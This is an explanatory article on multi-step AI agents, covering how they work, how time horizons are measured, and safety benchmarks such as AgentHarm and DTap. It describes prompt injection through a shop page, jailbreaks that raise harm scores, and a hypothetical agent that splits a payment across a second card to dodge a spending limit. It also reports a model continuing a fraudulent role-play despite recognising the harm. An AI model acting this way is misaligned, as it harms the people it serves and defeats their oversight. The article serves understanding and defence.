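# AI agents that act over many steps: misuse, delegated actions and safety

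## What an AI agent is and how it differs from a chatbot

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions through software tools, with limited human direction. A chatbot answers messages with text, and a person decides what to do with that text. An agent can carry out tasks itself, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying an invoice. Both usually run on the same kind of large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. They differ in the software around the model and in how much of the work people still do.

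An agent can do damage directly, while a chatbot mostly does it through its user, who has to run the malicious code or follow the bad advice. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agent products.

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. To decide which products to include, Staufer and colleagues required four things: the product works without constant user input, pursues high-level goals, changes things outside the conversation, and handles vague instructions on new tasks. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step guidance and have write access to a computer. They also grade autonomy from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only watches. In the same window, ChatGPT can answer a question at level 1 and operate websites at level 4,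 and users may not notice when a request moves from one level to the other. They caution that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and imply nothing about whether an agent has a mind.

### The loop

The machinery is simpler than the results suggest. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from the company that makes the Claude models, describes most agents as a language model using tools in a loop. One run goes like this:

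1. A goal comes in from the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.
2. The model writes a plan that breaks the goal into smaller jobs.
3. The model calls a tool, meaning a program or service such as a browser, a code runner, an email account or a payment system. The model itself only produces text. It writes out the tool's name and the inputs, and the surrounding software does the rest.
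4. The result comes back (a web page, an error message, a receipt) and the software adds it to what the model reads next. Anthropic calls this "ground truth", because it shows whether the last step worked.
5. The model revises the plan and picks the next action. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, sometimes hundreds of times.
6. The loop ends when the model reports the job finished, stops to ask the principal something, or hits a preset limit such as a maximum number of rounds.

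The software that runs this loop is called the scaffold. It gives the model its tools and its memory, which consists of whatever the scaffold saves and feeds back in later, such as notes, files or a database of past results. Without this memory, the model would start each call with no record of earlier ones. A scaffold can also let one model hand parts of the job to other model instances, called sub-agents, and then combine what they return. The full record of a run, including everything the agent read, reasoned, did and got back, is called a trajectory.

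Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand and the model only carries them out. This matters for safety because someone can inspect every path through a workflow before it runs, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so no one can inspect its path in advance.

### One errand, done twice

Suppose an office manager needs to restock the supply cupboard. She asks a chatbot what a ten-person office uses in a month, and it returns a list. She looks in the cupboard, crosses off the pens, checks the printer for the toner model, picks a shop, fills a basket and pays. If the chatbot listed the wrong toner, she finds out when she checks the printer.

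Now she gives the job to an agent, telling it to "restock the cupboard, under $200, by Friday." The agent can use her email, a browser, the stock spreadsheet and the company card.

1. The agent opens the spreadsheet and lists what is low. The manager no longer decides what to buy. If the spreadsheet is out of date, nobody looks in the cupboard.
2. It searches the web and settles on a shop. She has lost the choice of which sellers to trust.
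3. The usual toner is out of stock, so it takes a compatible brand. Whether a substitute will do was her call.
4. It opens an account with the shop and accepts the terms. Nobody at the office has agreed to them in any ordinary sense, or thought about handing over the address.
5. It pays, and with that goes the last chance to look at the basket and change her mind.
6. It files the receipt and reports success. She now judges the work from the agent's own summary, unless she opens the trajectory or waits for the box.

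Many products involve a human again at step 5. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, continues on its own once it has its instructions, according to Staufer and colleagues.

An approval prompt does not guarantee that the user will consider the action, though. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). For the same article, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, swapped one routine prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A classifier, a separate model that checks each action and blocks the risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making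 the case for its own product, and testers in a practice environment had less to lose than people working on their own machines, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts wear people down, and adds that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier.

### What makes one agent riskier than another

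The supply order is harmless because little can go wrong and most of the items can be returned. Five properties determine how far this is true of other errands.

The first consideration is an agent's reach, meaning what its tools allow it to do. An agent without a payment tool cannot pay anyone, even if it reasons badly, but it can still mislead its user, who might then pay. Narrow tools, such as one that books meeting rooms, keep reach small. A browser or a code runner lets an agent do nearly everything a person can do at a keyboard.

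An agent's mistake is more serious when it can't be undone, as when the agent sends an email rather than saving a draft. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. It judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, and found that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Claude made these ratings, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

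The number of steps matters because errors compound. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 100 steps has no errors about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Real agents do better because they read results and fix some of their mistakes, but a wrong choice that triggers no error message tends to go uncorrected. Long runs are also harder to supervise. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. An agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, is therefore relevant to risk as well as usefulness.

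An agent can take many actions while a person is still reading about one of them. This leaves less time to intervene, so a stop button is important. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

A flaw in a language model can cause wider trouble than one clerk's bad habit, because it turns up in every agent built on that model, possibly on the same day. Nearly all the products in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

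### What 177,000 tools can do

Reach is the easiest of these to measure from outside, because developers publish many of their tools. Since November 2024, most developers have used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, the packages in which developers distribute them. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen experts checked samples and agreed with the sorting 81% of the time.

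About half of the tools that developers publish (50.6%) only read information, and 36% take actions. But tools that take actions rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among downloads of tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

General-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove much of the rise. Tools for open-ended settings like these grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that could act. Growth is therefore fastest among the tools that are hardest to write limits for. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk and an obvious place for a check, whereas a browser tool can use the same action to download a needed file or malware.

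Most action tools are for medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the exception, and the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The 65% is a rough estimate because it relies on downloads, which record installations but not how often the tool then ran. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures, and Stein had to assume that each installation used every tool on the server once. The data leave out private tools and the connectors built into commercial chatbots, and they are heavily skewed towards programmers, with software and IT servers accounting for 90% of downloads. The trend looks reliable, but the exact level does not. The figure is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8%, since much of the "action" consists of editing files that someone can restore.

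### From Auto-GPT to late 2026

Agents of this kind reached a wide public in spring 2023. On March 30 Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, released Auto-GPT, free software that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop and gave it a database for memory (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). About a week later a user told a copy named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that it searched the web for information about nuclear weapons, tried and failed to enlist a second AI agent, and posted two tweets to 19 followers. Auto-GPT was hardly more effective at useful work, often repeating steps without progress while the bill for GPT-4 grew. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) looked ahead to later systems. They named four characteristics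 that make a system more of an agent: it works out for itself how to reach a goal, affects the world without a human in between, behaves as if aiming at a measurable objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over time. They expected profit and military rivalry to push such systems into use, with their limitations "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy". They most feared slow, widespread harms that build up from actions that look trivial one at a time, and they insisted that calling a system an agent does not shift responsibility away from people.

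Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 24 either launched or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. They include computer-use agents, which operate a screen by clicking and typing, and coding agents such as Claude Code. Programming was the most common use, making up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample by early 2026. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds, but the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, and some systems of several agents ran for hours. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, though experienced users also interrupted more often. Auto-GPT's users had to turn on "continuous mode" themselves, but the ordinary setting is now close to it. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated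 check the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, in place of step-by-step human approval, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

### Three ways harm arises

Kahn warned in an April 2023 article that people could use agents for cyberattacks and fraud, and that an agent might make purchases its user never intended. Those are two of the three routes to harm, all of which the supply order can illustrate.

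The first is misuse by the principal. Suppose the manager is a thief who tells the agent to order goods on other people's cards. The agent does as asked, and she intends the harm. Asking her to approve each step protects no one, so the safeguards have to come from the company that makes the model or the services the agent calls.

An outsider can also hijack the agent. Suppose the manager is honest, but a shop's page contains instructions for any agent reading it to send the order to a different address. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. Here the principal is the victim, and requiring her approval could help if the approval request showed enough detail for her to notice the changed address.

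An AI agent can exceed its instructions even when no one intends harm. Suppose a manager tells an agent to keep an order under $200, but the order comes to $230. The agent finds a second card saved in the browser and splits the payment so that each charge is under $200. The manager never allowed that, and no outsider suggested it. Asking her before the payment goes through would be enough to prevent the mistake.

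Other authors classify these cases differently. Stein counts hijacking as misuse, since a criminal stands behind it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore for organisations that run their own agents, lists failure of the agent, manipulation from outside and malfunction of a tool, but has no separate entry for an owner who means harm. Separating the cases by who wanted the harmful act shows designers of safeguards whom they can trust. It also shows why investigators usually need the trajectory to tell the cases apart, since a bank statement may look the same whether the principal, an outsider or nobody intended the payment.

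## How long a task an agent can carry through

A person who wants to misuse an agent needs it to finish the job, and for years agents could rarely finish a long one. A fraud that runs for weeks needs convincing accounts, letters that agree with one another and somewhere for the money to go, and a mistake in any of these can end it. A chatbot could write one of the letters, but a person had to coordinate the scheme. Early agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the single steps, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. This weakness gave the public some unplanned protection, but it held back honest users just as much.

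### How errors compound

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. An agent with a 99% success rate per step therefore completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, while one with a 99.9% rate completes it about 90% of the time. A tester would need hundreds of single-step trials to tell these two agents apart. Over 1,000 steps, the better agent succeeds about 37% of the time and the other almost never does.

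This calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. Suppose instead that the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes. A step that goes wrong 1% of the time then leaves an uncorrected error only 0.1% of the time, so the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, although it is no better at each step. Error messages and failed tests therefore greatly help an agent complete long tasks, provided it reads them correctly.

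Checking can also do harm, because an agent may "fix" something that was right. If its checks spoil one correct step in a thousand, its 90% chance of finishing the task drops to about 82%. If they spoil one in a hundred, the chance drops to 33%, which is worse than not checking at all. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, reports that language models sometimes abandon correct answers when someone prompts them to reconsider. It also describes experiments in which early mistakes made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first, which breaks the assumption that steps are independent. Alibaba's Qwen3, when it reasoned first, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn.

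### Measuring tasks in human time

Steps are hard to count consistently, because one agent may do in one command what another does in five. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure and calls it the time horizon.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs where it cheated the scoring. METR plots the agent's success against the logarithm of the human time and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

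An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate averages very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

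When METR announced the measure in March 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues later estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. They found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have sped up since 2024. They listed greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, the two quantities in the calculations above, among the main causes.

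Within a year, the test was becoming too easy to measure the newest models precisely. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January. Soon afterwards it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is wide because the suite has few very long tasks, people often guessed how long those would take a human, and the newest models pass nearly all the others. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

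*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, introduced a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold if it doubles every seven months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

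The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis of METR's earlier data with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then increases sharply for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a far smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

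### The half-life model

Someone who hands an agent the company card will want better odds than 50% or even 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to calculate it. He noticed that METR's first results look much like radioactive decay, as if an agent had the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it had already come. Its 50% horizon is then its half-life, and its chance of completing a task is

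S(t) = 2^(-t/h)

where t is the time a person would need and h is the 50% horizon. This is p^n again, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

An agent with a 10-hour horizon completes 10-hour tasks half the time. On this model, a 20-hour task is like two 10-hour tasks in a row, so the agent completes it 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Its 80% horizon is the task length t, in hours, for which 2^(-t/10) = 0.8, or about 3.2 hours. Its 99% horizon is about 9 minutes, and its 99.9% horizon is about 52 seconds.

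Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the newer pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the lag is a little under two years.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The half-life model assumes a constant failure rate, which implies that the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. The first figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give 25%. By March 2026, METR's estimates for it were about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, which gives 36%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted when METR released its GPT-5 result that the 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The half-life model predicts 44 minutes. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March 2026, so the GPT-5 ratio may have changed since. Ratios this noisy cannot confirm the model, but they show that it is roughly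 right.

A constant failure rate does not fit human performance well. In METR's data, human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success rate would fall to about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve might combine results from strong and weak testers.

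In 2026 Ord changed his mind about agents too. Later analyses had fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = 2^(-(t/h)^k). When k equals 1, this is the half-life model, and when k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. For the best models, k was between 0.6 and 0.9. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's new conclusion that "their hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on", where the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 10-hour horizon, with k = 0.7 for the second.

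| Chance of success | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 41 minutes |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 25% | 20 hours | 27 hours |
| 6% | 40 hours | 72 hours |

If the failure rate does fall as a task goes on, the half-life model overestimates an agent's chance of success on short tasks that need high reliability and underestimates it on long tasks that the agent will probably fail.

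Zhao shows that curves like these cannot reveal how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Imagine an agent with a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks, which suit it, and one hour on the rest. It completes about 47% of 10-hour tasks and 44% of 20-hour tasks. Its failure rate is constant within each task and differs only between tasks, but because doubling the length barely lowers its success rate, an analyst might conclude that it becomes less likely to fail as it works. GPT-5's results, with a third of the tasks always passed and a third always failed, look very much like this kind of mixture.

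Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. If every task has its own constant failure rate, succeeding in four out of four runs of a task is as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long, so requiring four successes should shrink the horizon to a quarter. In METR's data it shrinks by a factor of only about 2.4, according to an analysis that Zhao cites. On Zhao's model, this means the failure rate rises during a task, which is the opposite of Ord's later view.

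That inference assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this by giving two open models the same opening steps as part of a shorter or a longer job. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when the job was twice as long, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for much of the drop. The exercises were artificial, but the results make it hard to trust either account of how the failure rate changes. The half-life formula is still useful for rough estimates near the measured 50% and 80% points. The figure of 9 minutes at 99% is an extrapolation that nobody has checked, and the alternative curve gives a sixth of that time.

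### Tidy tasks and paid work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, and those in the original suite are scored by computer. METR acknowledges that most jobs are messier, and compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

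Training may widen this gap. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest where a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In another task, models designed new AI tests for METR, whose staff found none of them useful. Even there the models had improved. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

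The sharpest version of the complaint is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Ramez Naam, an author and investor, took figures that OpenAI and Google had published about agents doing their employees' real work. Faisal reports that, at 80% success, these figures imply horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam's comparison has two weaknesses. METR did not measure the longer horizons, which were converted from a general index of AI ability. The 80% level is also very sensitive to impossible assignments, as critics pointed out to Naam. If one real request in five is hopeless, because a file is missing or the idea is wrong, no agent reaches 80% at any task length.

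A half-life model that starts from 80% success on 16-minute tasks would predict 50% success on tasks of only 50 minutes. OpenAI's own results look better than that. They come from *Research acceleration* (2026), which is also the source of Naam's figures for the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. If the 80% and 46% figures describe similar work, success on real tasks is uneven, with agents failing many short tasks and completing many long ones.

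The Remote Labor Index tests the objection most directly, because it consists of real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Reviewers judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

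The critics are right that benchmark horizons exaggerate what an agent can do in an ordinary job. Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the projects, and freelance work is tidier than employment because a client has to be able to explain it to a stranger. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met its standard for an employee. But a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress stops at tidy tasks. Anyone who relies on the messiness of real work to protect against misuse should expect that protection to weaken.

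### What repeated attempts change

An agent's time horizon describes its performance on a single attempt, but a person can run the agent on the same task many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1-(1-p)^k. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 10-hour horizon completes a 40-hour task about 6% of the time. The chance of at least one success rises to 48% with ten attempts and 90% with 36.

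Checking partway helps much more. Suppose the 40-hour task has four 10-hour stages, and the user can tell after each one whether it worked. The agent completes the task 28% of the time if it gets five attempts at the whole task, but 88% of the time if it gets up to five attempts at each stage, which takes no more work in total. This is error repair on a larger scale, where the user or a test program detects the errors.

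Both calculations are too optimistic about real agents. When the same agent repeats a task, its attempts tend to fail for the same reason. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks, and more attempts at those would not have helped. An agent that persists with an impossible task may also start looking for a way around its limits. Retries also depend on a check that reliably separates successes from failures. If one attempt in sixteen succeeds, and the check passes every success but also a tenth of the failures, then 60% of the results that pass are failures.

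Under the formula, an agent is more useful to people who need only one success. The office manager who sends an agent to buy toner needs the first payment to be right, so the 99% row of the table matters for her. A thief who can run the agent all night and discard the failures can work from the bottom row, so an agent that is too unreliable for her can be good enough for him. If the failure rate falls during a task, as Ord now thinks, the difference is larger, because the agent does worse than the formula predicts on her short task and better on his long one.

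This helps most in software, where a program either runs or crashes, another attempt takes some computing time, and many copies can work at once. Much of the work behind documented cyber operations has these features, although a failed attempt against a live system can set off an alarm.

Failed attempts are a much bigger obstacle in physical work than in software. Suppose an amateur wants to cast a bronze bell with an agent's advice, and each casting takes two weeks and has a 10% chance of success. A 90% chance of at least one success requires 22 castings, which would take most of a year and a great deal of bronze, while 22 attempts at a program might take an evening. A cracked bell also does not show whether the alloy, the mould or the pouring was at fault, so the agent has little basis for correcting its advice. The agent can explain how to pour, but the amateur still has to learn to do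 it, so practice will raise the odds only as fast as the amateur learns.

Failed trials can also expose a secret project, because purchases and accidents attract attention. If each failure carries a 10% chance of exposure, someone with a 10% chance of success per trial has only about a 53% chance of succeeding before being caught, even with unlimited materials. An agent can still help by raising the chance that each trial works, and researchers have run laboratory trials with novices to try to measure how much AI advice raises it.

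## Recognising harmful work that is spread over many steps

A harmful project is harder to recognise when an agent works on it for days, because the work is split into hundreds of small actions, most of which look like office work. Developers built their first safeguards for chatbots, where harm is usually visible in a question or an answer.

### Judging one request at a time

A chatbot's safeguards work on a single exchange. The model is trained to refuse certain requests, and a classifier may also check the request and the draft answer and block them if they look dangerous. Judging each exchange separately works well when the harm is clear from the text itself. For example, anyone can recognise a threatening letter, or a request for one, without knowing anything else about the user.

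An agent's user may state only a goal and never type the request that the classifier should catch. Much of the relevant information arrives later, in files and web pages. The meaning of a step also depends on the steps around it. For example, an agent might look up where a woman works, when her shift ends and which florist is nearest. The user could be her husband planning a birthday surprise or a stranger stalking her. None of the three searches shows which, and a classifier that blocked all such searches would mostly stop harmless errands.

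Trajectory-level judgement means assessing the whole run instead. The stalker's trajectory might include a message from the woman telling him to leave her alone. But it might contain nothing suspicious if the evidence is in another session or never reaches the agent.

*AgentBoundary* (2026), a paper on testing agents that use tools, points out that well-known refusal tests designed for chatbots, such as XSTest and SORRY-Bench, do not track tool use or forbidden changes to an agent's surroundings.

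### The buyer in Moscow

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a user in Russia who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user had Claude help buy goods with civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar wafers and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude looked for suppliers, drafted requests for quotes in three languages and wrote tender documents. It also worked with browser agents to gather prices for roughly 40 items per tender. These are all ordinary purchasing tasks, and Anthropic explains that such cases are hard to identify because the requests "seem individually mundane".

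Claude also wrote briefings for the user's director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer who saw only a request for a quote would have no reason to object, but one who had also read a briefing would see the same email very differently. Blocking only the briefings would not have stopped the buying, so a safeguard had to connect the briefings to the purchases. Anthropic banned the account, although it could not confirm that the final customers for some of the orders had any link to the Russian government or defence industry.

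In another case from the same report, a studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas produced about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play product, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible even in a complete conversation, so recognising the fraud required looking at the whole operation. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning did mention the harm, but Claude continued in character.

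### AgentHarm

Most experiments have tested the easier question of whether a model with tools refuses an openly harmful task. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has 110 such tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, with variations bringing the total to 440 tasks. Each task needs two to eight simulated tools, which have no effect outside the test. In one task, the agent has to find a forger and order a false passport by email. Every task also has a harmless version, which in this case is to find a consulate's website and report a lost passport by email.

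The harm score measures how much of a written checklist the agent completes, such as using the right tools in the right order and emailing the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, for example whether the email asks for a passport. The score separates an agent that does damage from one that agrees to help but fails at the task. A second judge reads all the agent's messages to record refusals, because some agents refuse only after using several tools.

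The researchers also adapted a chatbot jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The table shows results for four leading models of the time.

| Model | Tasks refused | Harm score | Harm score with jailbreak | Score on harmless twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 68.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 56.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 72.7% | 89.9% |
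| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 80.5% | 77.7% |

The agents remained capable after the jailbreak. On the harmful tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet then accepted, it scored 81.9%, almost the same as on the harmless versions.

To compare agents with chatbots, the researchers rewrote 76 of the tasks so that they needed only a text answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions but only 50% of the agent versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%, a gap of only a few tasks, but all four models compared refused less often as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that refusal training had concentrated on chat and did not fully carry over to agents. Adding an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal activity cut GPT-4o's harm score from 48.4% to 16.6%, but Mistral Large 2's only from 82.2% to 69.1%.

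AgentHarm provides little evidence about cases like the Moscow buyer's. Its tasks are openly malicious and arrive in one message, so a system that judges single requests well could catch all of them. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conversations of several turns, which is closer to real misuse. The agents completed substantially more of AgentHarm's illicit tasks in these conversations than in response to a single prompt.

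### Newer models and less obvious tasks

Newer models refuse openly harmful requests far more reliably than earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 refused all but one of 150 malicious coding requests, according to its system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. Anthropic considers that test too easy to be of much further use.

Refusal still depended on the software around the model. When Anthropic ran 49 malicious prompts ten times each in Claude Code, Opus 4.6 refused 83.2% of them. Anthropic then added instructions and a reminder, shown whenever the agent opened a file, to consider whether the file was malicious. The refusal rate rose to 99.6%, and failures fell from about 82 runs to two. Success on a separate set of harmless and dual-use prompts also rose, from 91.8% to 95.6%, so the model was not simply refusing more requests of every kind.

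Models do much worse on tasks where the harm is less obvious. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks, including SafePro, which has 275 tasks from 51 occupations. Most models behaved unsafely in about half or more of these tasks, although they understood what was unsafe. Safety instructions lowered the rates of unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%. The review also cites research in which refusal rates changed by 30–70% when inputs exceeded 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), which an agent can collect in one long job.

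Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built working imitations of more than 50 environments, including Gmail and PayPal, for *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. Their judges inspect the state of an environment after the agent has acted, for instance to see whether a forbidden payment went through. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the researchers used an automated attacker to find effective attacks. When the user was the attacker, OpenClaw running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro carried out the harmful task in 59.6% of cases. Claude Code, the most robust agent, did so in over a quarter of cases. These figures are not comparable with AgentHarm's plain refusal rates, because the attacks were tuned to succeed.

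Agents resisted requests for harmful content fairly well, but did worse when they had to follow information through several steps to see the risk, as when confidential data leaves a company through a series of ordinary operations. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. Chen and colleagues suspect that these agents call several tools in one batch without considering what each call will do. A safeguard that checks only for a refusal in the final answer would count such a run as safe.

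### Whether the benchmarks agree

AgentHarm is still in use two years later. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) uses 101 matched pairs of harmful and benign requests from it, alongside tests of computer use and household robots. Researchers now have dozens of such benchmarks, and a company could pick the one that makes its model look best.

Li and colleagues checked how much this choice matters by running 12 models on four benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

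Some of this disagreement is unsurprising because the four benchmarks test different things. AgentHarm tests misuse by the user, two others test prompt injection, and the fourth tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach a target. A model that refuses a user's harmful request may still obey instructions hidden in a web page. Because only AgentHarm tests misuse, the comparison cannot show whether two misuse benchmarks would disagree, and its sample of 12 models is small. But it gives buyers good reason to distrust any claim that a model is a "safe agent" based on one benchmark.

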